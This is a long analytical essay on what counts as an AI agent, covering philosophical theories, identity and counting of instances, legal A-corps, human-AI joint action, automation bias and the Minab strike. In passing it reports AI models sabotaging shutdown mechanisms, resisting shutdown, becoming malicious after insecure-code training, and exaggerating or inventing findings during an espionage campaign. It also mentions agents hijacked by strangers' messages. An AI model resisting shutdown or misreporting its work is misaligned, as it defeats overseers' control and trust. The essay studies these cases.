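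Another difficulty is that people can withhold standing unjustly. American courts once refused to hear enslaved people testify against white defendants. This was wrong partly because enslaved people had reasons and commitments of their own. So even if standing determines who can be held to account under present practices, we seem to need to look at capacities again to decide who ought to have it.

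### Profiles and scores

Chai and Railton do look at capacities, but they doubt that a single scale can rank them. They describe an agent's profile along seven dimensions:

- representing its surroundings, itself and its options
- having goals and directing resources towards them
- estimating the value of each option
- choosing and starting an action
- planning and monitoring itself over time
- learning when results differ from expectations
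- doing all of this without outside control

Chai and Railton are willing to call both a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner agents with low profiles. The larva can't plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle. The vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start when dust builds up. They don't count a grain of sand as an agent, even if a current happens to carry it along a path similar to the larva's.

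A profile can show that two systems called "agents" have little in common. It doesn't set a minimum for each capacity, and Chai and Railton don't provide a way to measure the capacities. They don't require consciousness for agency, and they see little reason to think that current AI agents have conscious experiences.

The Functional Intentionality Test does produce a number. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose that evaluators watch a system carry out planning tasks, use tools and cope with interruptions, then score it from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. Purpose (P) is having a stable objective, and foresight (F) is anticipating consequences. Volition (V) means starting things without a prompt. Temporal commitment (T) means sticking to a plan over time, and coherence (C) means that the steps and explanations fit together. The result is the average:

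score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Levels 1, 2 and 3 start at scores of 1, 2 and 3, and level 4 starts at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari describe a hypothetical system that drafts contracts for a lawyer and revises clauses without being asked. They estimate its score at about 3.0, which is level 3, and suggest requiring the lawyer to approve important clauses. Developers could also lower the score by changing the system's design, for example by shortening its memory to reduce its temporal commitment.

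Chiappetta and Mahari justify their test partly by pointing out that courts infer intent from conduct. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also defends a functional approach to artificial intention in law. But when a court infers that a defendant meant to steal, it already assumes that he has a mind and is trying to find out what he intended. The same conduct by a machine doesn't support that assumption. Chiappetta and Mahari accept this and say that their test measures behaviour, not consciousness or moral agency.

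The averaging causes a more practical problem. A system that starts everything and foresees nothing is much more worrying than one that foresees everything and starts nothing, but the two get the same result if their other scores match. Chiappetta and Mahari partly deal with this by recommending different safeguards for different combinations of scores. They also say that the test is unvalidated, that nobody has established whether evaluators would agree, and that a system might behave differently when tested.

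### One AI agent under each account

Companies' definitions of an agent are easier to meet. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition of the term and quotes OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The OpenClaw agents in the trials by Shapira and colleagues clearly fit that description.

Those agents had long-term memory, but they often waited for instructions, gave in to pressure and failed to foresee damage. An evaluator might reasonably give them 2 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 1 for volition, 3 for temporal commitment and 2 for coherence. These illustrative guesses average 1.8, which is level 1. Another evaluator who gave 2 for volition would get 2.0, which is level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari consider standard monitoring sufficient at low levels but call for approval checkpoints and restricted tools at moderate ones, so a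 one-point difference in a single score could change the safeguards.

| Account | Is an OpenClaw agent an agent? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account of action | Disputed | It depends on whether the model's internal states count as beliefs and intentions |
| Keshet | No, not a responsible one | Its language model has only derived intentionality |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, if the timer and memory files count as part of it | It answers messages, starts on a timer and can rewrite its own instructions |
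| Johnson | No, but it matters morally | It carries its makers' intentions and has no free intentions of its own |
| Fenoglio | No | People answer for what it does |
| Chai and Railton | Yes, with an uneven profile | It can plan and use tools, but people set most of its goals |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | Level 1 or 2 on the guesses above | It has a persistent memory but little foresight or initiative |

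Better evidence about the model's internal states could affect the verdict under the standard account, and a new version of OpenClaw could quickly change the profile and the score. Fenoglio's answer would change only if people changed their institutions. None of these answers settles whether the furniture shop should let its assistant open bank details, because an assistant with a low score and full access to customer records can still leak them.

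## Which part of an AI system would be the agent

Before anyone can score the furniture shop's assistant or ask whether it has intentions, they have to decide what "the assistant" is. If the shopkeeper says that the AI leaked the file, she could mean any of these:

- the weights, which also run in a thousand other shops
- the instance that read the stranger's message
- that instance together with its instructions, memory files and access to the mailbox
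- the character that signs the shop's e-mails
- a group of instances, if the assistant had passed part of the job to copies of itself

This is an example of the boundary choice that Abel and colleagues described. The choice matters in practice because ending the instance doesn't change the weights, and retraining the weights doesn't remove a bad instruction from a memory file.

### Counting the agents in one story

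Suppose a developer sells the assistant to 1,000 shops. Each shop has its own instance of model A, its own mailbox and its own memory files, and every instance plays the same character, a polite clerk called Robin. At the furniture shop, the conversation grows too long for the model to process, so the instance writes notes for a new instance of model A and stops. A month later the developer moves only this shop to model B, which takes over the mailbox, the memory files and the second instance's unfinished conversation.

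| What counts as one agent | Number of agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 2 | Model A and model B |
| One model running on one conversation | 1,002 | The first 1,000 instances, the successor and model B's instance |
| A conversation, whichever model continues it | 1,000 or 1,001 | The notes may continue the old conversation or start a new one |
| An account with its software and memory | 1,000 | The furniture shop keeps the same account throughout |
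| A character | 1 or 2 | Both models present Robin, but each does so with its own weights |
| A group with a shared goal | 1 to 1,002 | It depends on which instances treat one another's success as their own |

Which row applies depends on the question. Someone predicting leaks should look at the weights, because a model that leaks files at one organization will probably do so at others. The account matters more for preventing leaks, since the permissions and memory belong to it. The last row is the hardest to fill in, and groups can be large. About 1,200 instances coordinated in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

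### What a person is talking to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the user is talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix means that it behaves as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists what Chalmers requires of an AI conversation partner. It has to be a single system that processes the user's words and produces the replies. It should last through the conversation and have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, and a theory of the system should attribute those same beliefs and desires to it. The model's weights don't meet these requirements because they don't change during a conversation and they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. The hardware doesn't meet them either, because a server in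 New York may produce one reply and a server in Texas the next, and each server handles many conversations at once.

The remaining candidate is what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, which is an instance regardless of the hardware it runs on. But a service can switch models partway through a conversation, as the furniture shop's did. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances that each continue the conversation from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objected that this focuses on the mechanics and leaves out experience. That is a fair objection to a theory of minds, but someone investigating a leak needs to know the mechanics.

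Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model produces a new mind. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them later. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the line began and steered the words towards that ending. If another model had taken over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", it would have read the same text but computed its own intermediate results, and might have ended the line with "habit". When the same model moves to another server, it recomputes almost exactly the same results, so Beckmann and Butlin accept that the same instance can continue.

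Beckmann and Butlin use these stored results against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. Birch argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. They reply that when the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has read 100 tokens, its next prediction draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. This is a good reply to the charge that the connections are thin. Birch could still answer that the same model can rebuild all of these links from the transcript, so they contain nothing that the transcript and the weights don't already determine.

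### Characters and the models that produce them

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's text-predicting model, did not seem to be an agent overall, although a prompt could make it behave as if it had goals. Janus called the model a simulator and the things it produces simulacra. Given the opening of a murder mystery, a base model (one trained only to predict text) can write both the murderer's plan and the detective's plan to catch him without sharing either goal. Similarly, the laws of physics produce people with plans but have no plans of their own. Janus said this view holds only if training really produced a predictor and not something with other aims.

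Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that people should describe a chatbot as playing a role. In a game of twenty questions, a model asked to think of an object doesn't have to settle on one. If the player asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the model may name different objects, all consistent with its earlier replies. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) develops this picture of a model playing many characters at once. The 2023 paper also warned that a model that is only playing a role can still do real harm if it can send e-mail or access a bank account.

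Base models fit these accounts better than products do, because developers train products further. Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, which makes Claude, updated the idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They argue that a model learns many characters by predicting text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They freely attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as a reader would to a character in a novel, but are wary of attributing them to the network that produces it.

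Their best evidence comes from cases where training on one task unexpectedly changed a model's behaviour elsewhere. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that sabotaging a customer's program is evidence of a malicious character, but following an instruction is not. Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and that appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

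Anthropic also tries to shape the character by training Claude with a written constitution that describes the traits and values it should have. Marks and colleagues think this document partly creates the character. They also recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, because so many AI systems in fiction are bad examples.

The selected character is fairly stable, but a conversation can move a model away from it. Lu and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and compared the networks' activity. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant. The researchers then repeatedly asked a model, Qwen 3 32B, about its own experience. Its activity drifted away from that of the default assistant, and its replies began to include claims that it was conscious. When the researchers limited the drift, the claims stopped.

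Beckmann and Butlin tested how such a character persists between replies. They took a conversation in which Qwen had already drifted and edited the model's stored results, but only for the words the model had written. When asked "who are you?", the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, while the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. This small experiment on one model suggests that the character persists partly because the model draws on its own earlier turns.

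Beckmann and Butlin suggest two ways to count minds by character. The first counts a new mind whenever a conversation moves to a different stable character. If Robin drifted into claiming to be conscious while writing an e-mail, the furniture shop would have a new agent from that point on, with full access to its predecessor's memory. The second counts a character as a single mind wherever the same model produces it. Robin would then be one agent in 999 shops, and could believe opposite things in two of them because customers had told it different stories. Beckmann and Butlin don't think either oddity is decisive, and they keep both views alongside the plain virtual instance.

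For safety, it matters more whether the character is the system's only source of goals. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In the other, it is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for reasons nobody can see. Making the character safe would make the system safe in the first picture, but in the second the shopkeeper could know Robin well and still have little idea what the system might do when the stakes were high. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Evidence from base models cannot settle the question, because developers now also reward models for completing long tasks, and those rewards need not favour behaviour that fits any familiar character.

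The first picture still involves risk. *Simulators vs Agents*, an introduction to a 2025 series of posts, points out that a system may behave safely only because it is simulating something safe, and that it can also simulate dangerous characters.

### The argument that AI agents have no stable identity

In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that people should stop treating AI agents built on language models as normal agents. They think observers must at least be able to tell an agent apart from its surroundings and recognise it when somebody restarts it. It must also remain the same agent during a session, and its statements and actions must not contradict one another.

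They trace the trouble to four features of language models. A model keeps no record between calls. Its output is partly random, and a small change in wording can change it greatly. Everything reaches the model as text, even the description of the agent it is supposed to be.

Perrier and Bennett think adding memory doesn't solve this, because a memory file is just more text in the prompt. Two agents can share a model and parts of a memory store, and one agent can switch between stores. Logs of an agent's commands are a partial record, but different phrasing might have led to different commands. Perrier and Bennett also suspect that making these systems more rigid would reduce the versatility that makes them useful.

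They consider the objection that people and companies change too. They answer that a person persists however others describe her, and that a company persists because of reliable legal practices. But the company example gives good reason to doubt their conclusion, because a company's identity depends on contracts, accounts and a registration number, which all exist outside any employee's mind. The shop's assistant could also get a stable identity from its account, permissions and memory files, even though the model retains nothing between calls. The argument is strong against treating the model alone as a lasting agent, but weaker against treating the whole system as one.

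Sensitivity to wording is harder to answer. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested kept their names and files, but a stranger's message could change what they were working towards, and a registration number would not have helped. Researchers can measure how often this happens, and Perrier and Bennett accept that the seriousness of the problem is largely an empirical question. They want developers to test how stable an agent's identity is before and after release. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) takes up this task.

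### Why a court needs to count

Courts cannot wait for philosophers to agree on which row of the table identifies the agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and none of the surviving systems admits to approving the connection.

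Arbel and colleagues say the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They want both because even a careful user cannot watch every decision an AI agent makes. Similarly, if a Walmart employee murdered people, suing Walmart would not be enough, since the employee knew the plan and could have stopped.

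They use an example of twins to explain why the units treated as agents must be defined by their goals. Suppose Anna is punished whenever she or Betty does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this will never deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one alone still fails, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. Instances of a model could resemble either pair. A thousand copies of Robin might all want customers to get help, or each might want to help its own customers personally.

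The same uncertainty affects safety policies. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because some models have tried to avoid shutdown. According to Arbel and colleagues, this can only work if the weights are the right unit. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt added that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Perhaps the existence of other copies reduces resistance, but the added wording also made the shutdown sound more serious.

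### The A-corp

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are.

An AI manager would receive a secret cryptographic key and could issue limited permissions to other systems. It might let one copy inspect network settings but not change them, and let another spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each permission against a public registry, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate. Any action taken with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own. The A-corp could not blame a rogue copy, because the law would not recognise any smaller AI actor inside it.

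If the furniture shop's assistant ran as an A-corp, the customer would have one defendant to sue, no matter how many instances and models had handled the mailbox. The records would show which permission had allowed the file's release. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could reach their other assets in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave full control to a system with different goals could lose everything. In one example, a copy of Claude booking a flight to Istanbul might let a copy booking one to Copenhagen look up the price of a car to the airport, but do nothing more. A-corps that shared control badly would run out of money, and the survivors would tend to act as agents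 with coherent goals, without a court having to discover what those goals were.

The case for thin identity is convincing because it relies on familiar technology and on company law that already allows for changing staff. The case for thick identity depends on AI systems protecting resources to further their goals. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour when legal payoffs change. But Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not write better essays when success would fund outcomes they ranked highly. Neither result shows what a system would do after months of managing real money. As Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, the owners could also withdraw the money as dividends, which would leave the AI manager with little to lose.

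Voluntary registration would also miss many cases. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had the chance to ask for its credentials, and people buying illegal goods may prefer sellers without credentials. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should eventually require AI agents to register before they take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check for registration.

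They answer the charge of treating software as human by saying that incentives don't require fear or desire. A system only has to behave as if it pursues goals and adjust when the consequences of its actions change. This is close to Dennett's position, and it is enough for their purpose if the prediction is correct.

Another objection is that an AI system might behave well until it had enough resources to turn on people, and that an A-corp would help it acquire those resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that legal authorities could see and confiscate the resources, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend an order they profited from. These deterrents might restrain a system with something to lose, but not one that expected to gain more from a single attack than any court could take away. Arbel and colleagues concede that A-corps alone cannot solve alignment.

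A-corps could also come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that someone will receive the profits of automation in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps, redistribute the money and keep them out of critical sectors. This assumes that voters could still impose such rules on entities that had become very rich.

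## People and AI as a single acting system

An agent's boundary can also include people. When the furniture shop's assistant leaked a customer's file, one answer to who did it was that the clerk and the assistant did it together. Some writers go further and argue that such a pair is a unit in its own right, so anyone who studies the two separately will misunderstand what happened.

The sociologist Bruno Latour (1999), in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, compared two American slogans about guns. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. In the first slogan the gun turns a good citizen into a criminal, and in the second it only speeds up what the person would have done anyway. Latour thought both sides wrongly treated the person and the gun as fixed. Suppose an angry man wants to injure someone but isn't strong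 enough, so he fetches a gun. If he still only wants to injure, the gun is a tool. But once he is holding the gun, he may want to kill instead. Latour concluded that the actor is the person and the gun together, which he called a "citizen-gun", rather than either one alone.

### The cockpit and the notebook

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins found a less dramatic example in airliners, after observing more than 100 flights from the cockpit. His paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how crews prepare to land. As the plane slows, they have to extend panels on the wings at the right speeds, or the wings may stop producing enough lift. These speeds depend on the plane's weight.

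About half an hour before landing, one pilot takes out a booklet and finds the card for the plane's weight. For 122,000 pounds, it lists 227 knots as the slowest safe speed with no panels extended and 128 knots as a landing speed. The pilots then slide markers, called speed bugs, to the important speeds on the rims of their dials. After that, they can watch the needle approach each marker instead of having to recall the numbers.

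Hutchins argued that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, through the card, the dials, the markers called speed bugs and what the pilots say to each other, and that speed bugs don't improve the pilots' own memories. The cockpit also has abilities that nobody planned. One marker is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points to any part of it, pilots know that they are within five knots of the target speed. A Boeing engineer told Hutchins that the specifications for a similar dial didn't give the marker's width.

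Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Andy Clark claimed that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind*, imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers say that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They identify four features of the case:

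- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant
- he can get the information easily
- he automatically accepts what he reads
- he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there

They think the first three are crucial but aren't sure about the fourth. An AI assistant that someone consults all day could easily have the first three, but it usually lacks the fourth because its advice is new to that person.

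The third feature is a problem for anyone who wants people to supervise AI. When a clerk automatically accepts the assistant's replies, it becomes more like a part of her own mind, and the two become a single system. But she has also stopped checking the replies, so she no longer provides the protection she was supposed to.

### Why the parts alone can mislead

The case for treating the combination as the unit of analysis has four steps:

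1. A person and a machine together produce some outcomes that neither would produce alone.
2. Each may also behave differently in the combination than it does alone.
3. A description of either part alone will therefore often predict the wrong outcome.
4. For prediction, the best unit is the one that gives the most accurate forecasts for the effort.

The first step proves little by itself. A letter needs both a writer and a pen, but nobody has to study the two together to predict what it will contain. The argument depends mainly on the second step. Suppose tests show that the shop's assistant wrongly attaches a private file to one reply in 100, and that the clerk, when asked to check a pile of replies, catches nine such mistakes out of ten. Multiplying the two failure rates gives a forecast of one leak in 1,000 replies. But if, after months of correct replies, she has come to approve everything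 unread, the real rate is one in 100, ten times the forecast, even though both tests were accurate.

Someone could fix the forecast by describing how the clerk behaves when she works with the assistant. That keeps the two parts separate, but the description of the clerk now includes the assistant. Clark and Chalmers make a similar point about Otto. We could explain his walk by saying he believed the address was in his notebook, but we would then have to mention the notebook to explain almost everything he did.

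One objection is that contributing to an outcome is not the same as acting. The speed card helps pilots land the plane, but it has no goals. Latour can accept this, because he uses the word "actant" for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. But he also concludes that actants must share responsibility for an action. This doesn't follow, because a gun can change what a man wants to do without being able to answer for what he does.

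The objection is stronger against the parts than against the whole system. By the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, a speed card isn't an agent, but the crew with its instruments behaves like one, because if the plane were heavier, the crew would pick another card and fly at different speeds.

It is harder to say where the combined system ends. Latour writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies". Kropp and Renner's discussion of automated healthcare in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility* includes medical staff, patients, instruments and machine learning systems. Treating a larger system as the actor may explain more, but it can also obscure the one part that somebody could change.

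### Nyholm's supervised machines

The philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that people and machines act together but doesn't treat them as equals. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), he argues that an automated car has fairly advanced agency. It pursues a destination using a representation of its surroundings, follows traffic rules, and defers to people who can stop or update it. But it can't discuss the reasons for what it does, so it isn't a responsible agent.

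Nyholm compares a self-driving car to a child. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting individually, because playing was the child's idea, but a child who rakes leaves because a parent said so is collaborating with the parent, even if the child does most of the work. The car is like the child raking leaves, since the passenger chooses where to go and designers and lawmakers set the rules. Nyholm says that an adult who gets a child to help rob a bank is still responsible, even if the child holds the gun and does most of the work, and that the same is true of commanders who use military robots.

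Treating people and AI as a single acting system leaves open which person is responsible. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the car, and Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". When one of Google's test cars hit a bus that year, Google accepted some of the responsibility. Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works. When a car's owner directs it and its maker updates it, the answers can be different people.

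One could object that the car isn't collaborating, because it doesn't know it shares a goal with anyone, and that people are just using it. This would change Nyholm's label more than his conclusion, since people are also responsible for the tools they use. A more serious problem is that his argument relies on supervision. He allows that there could be a responsibility gap if people lost control of a machine. A supervisor who could stop the machine but never notices a reason to is an awkward case between control and loss of control.

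### A spying campaign with a few human decisions

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code product to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. It attacked about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. The times in this table come from two examples in the report.

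| Part of the campaign | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Made the choice | Had almost no role |
| A break-in | Reviewed and approved it in 2–10 minutes | Worked for 1–4 hours |
| A theft of data | Approved what to take in 5–20 minutes | Worked for 2–6 hours |
| Keeping records | Had no role | Wrote all of them |

Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. These included when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in and whether to use stolen passwords.

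The case fits the argument for treating the people and the AI as a single actor. The group could not have worked at that speed without the AI, which made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. The model would probably not have attacked anyone on its own, because its developers had trained it to avoid such behaviour and the group had to deceive it about the purpose of the work. A forecast based only on the group's size would have underestimated the attack, and one based only on the model's usual behaviour might have missed it.

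The case also fits Nyholm's account. The people chose the victims and approved the important steps, so they are like the adult in the bank robbery, and most writers would class the case as misuse. The AI's large share of the work doesn't reduce the people's blame. The percentages are uncertain because Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude. Any planning or analysis the group did elsewhere would increase the human share of the work.

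The group also had to check Claude's work, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false password can be detected immediately by trying it, but many other kinds of bad advice look exactly like good advice until it is too late.

### How well people check AI advice

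Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated 50 breast scans on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, and saw suggestions that they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
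|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the radiologists had judged each scan independently, the suggestions would have made no difference. The gap between their results with good and bad advice shows that even experts with the scan in front of them often failed to catch the system's mistakes. It doesn't show that the system made them worse overall, because it includes the benefit of good advice as well as the damage from bad advice.

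In a larger experiment on a military task, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so trained officers might do better, or might do worse under pressure.

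Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in a 2024 review. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI helped most where people were the better judges. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to reduce performance, perhaps because people overruled it at the wrong times. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. This is good evidence for the second step of the argument, because the separate accuracy of the person and the machine was not enough to predict their accuracy together.

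These experiments show that "a person made the decision" may describe anything from making an independent judgement to merely clicking to approve, though human approval may still be useful.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts differ slightly. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

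US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a typical demonstration, in which a user selects a target the AI has detected, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, and orders the strike. A chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

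According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. They said Maven then included it among the recommended targets, and some staff at US Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, a failure Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

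Other accounts put less emphasis on the software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Public information showed a school at the site, and newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with only the old information had little reason to doubt the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that military computer systems did not share information with one another. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026.

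These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines make them seem. Clark and Chalmers imagine a second Otto, who walks to the wrong place because he once wrote the wrong street in his notebook, though his legs and eyesight work perfectly. Similarly, the mistake was in a record that both Maven and the officer relied on. Maven may have processed its records as designed, and the officer may have made a reasonable decision given what was on the screen. If so, asking whether the person or the AI failed would miss most of the explanation.

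In Hutchins's cockpit, the pilots put the speed card where both can see it, then check their markers against the card and against each other. By contrast, if the press accounts are right, the American military had the correct information about the school, but it did not reach the people who approved the strike.

Speed probably made such a failure more likely. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people presumably worked in parallel and had prepared targets in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. But commanders chose to use the time they saved to hit more targets, when they could have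 used some of it to check for schools.

A slower process might also have made the same mistake. O'Connor compares Minab with the *Vincennes*, an American warship whose overwhelmed crew, working without AI, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

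The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November 2026. Without them, outsiders can't tell how long anyone spent reviewing the school, what Maven displayed or who could have seen the analyst's note. These details matter more than the formal fact that a person decided, because they would help show whether the approval was a real check and whether the officer who gave it deserves much of the blame or was just the nearest person to blame.

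Even the military may not always have records of when it used AI. Asked about earlier strikes, a US spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific cases, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without these records, investigators can't work out how people and AI behave together.

After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The new checks could help if they compare old records with recent images. But if they rely on the same records, a second AI system could confirm the first one's mistake and make the officer more confident in it.

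## Companies and states as the actors

Most people would say that the Pentagon decided how many specialists in civilian harm it would employ. Neither Maven nor the officer who approved the Minab strike made that decision. Harari would call the Pentagon's decision a fiction because, in his view, only the people inside an organisation make decisions. The philosopher Christian List thinks that statements attributing decisions to organisations can be literally true.

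*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) builds on a theory that List and Philip Pettit set out in a 2011 book. Under this theory, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A furniture company can meet these conditions if its sales reports work as beliefs, its targets work as desires, and its staff act on both.

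Many groups don't count as agents. The pedestrians on a street have no common goal, and List thinks that strikers remain individuals who act together. He counts firms and states as agents because economists and political scientists can't explain their behaviour well otherwise. If the best explanation of a thing's behaviour requires it to have some property, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property, and we have the same kind of reason to believe in gravity. Unlike Dennett, List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent.

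A simple voting problem, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma, shows why "the company believes" can't always be short for "most of its directors believe".

### Three directors and an inconsistent majority

Suppose three directors have to decide whether to release an AI assistant. They agree to release it if and only if it has done well enough in safety tests and will keep customers' data secure.

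| | Did it do well enough in tests? | Will it keep data secure? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director is consistent, but the majority is not. It accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

The company therefore needs a procedure. If the directors vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, the company releases an assistant that two of the three would have held back. If they vote only on the release, the company holds the assistant back but can't justify this by pointing to what most directors think about the tests and the data. The directors' opinions are the same in both cases, so only the procedure explains the difference.

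With a third condition, such as that the assistant is legal to sell, a board that votes on each condition separately can release the assistant even though all three directors oppose it. This happens when each director doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No rule can simultaneously allow every consistent set of opinions, count all members equally, decide each question by the same method using only the votes on that question, and always give a complete and consistent result. The members' opinions still determine the group's, but in a more complicated way than by counting votes on each question.

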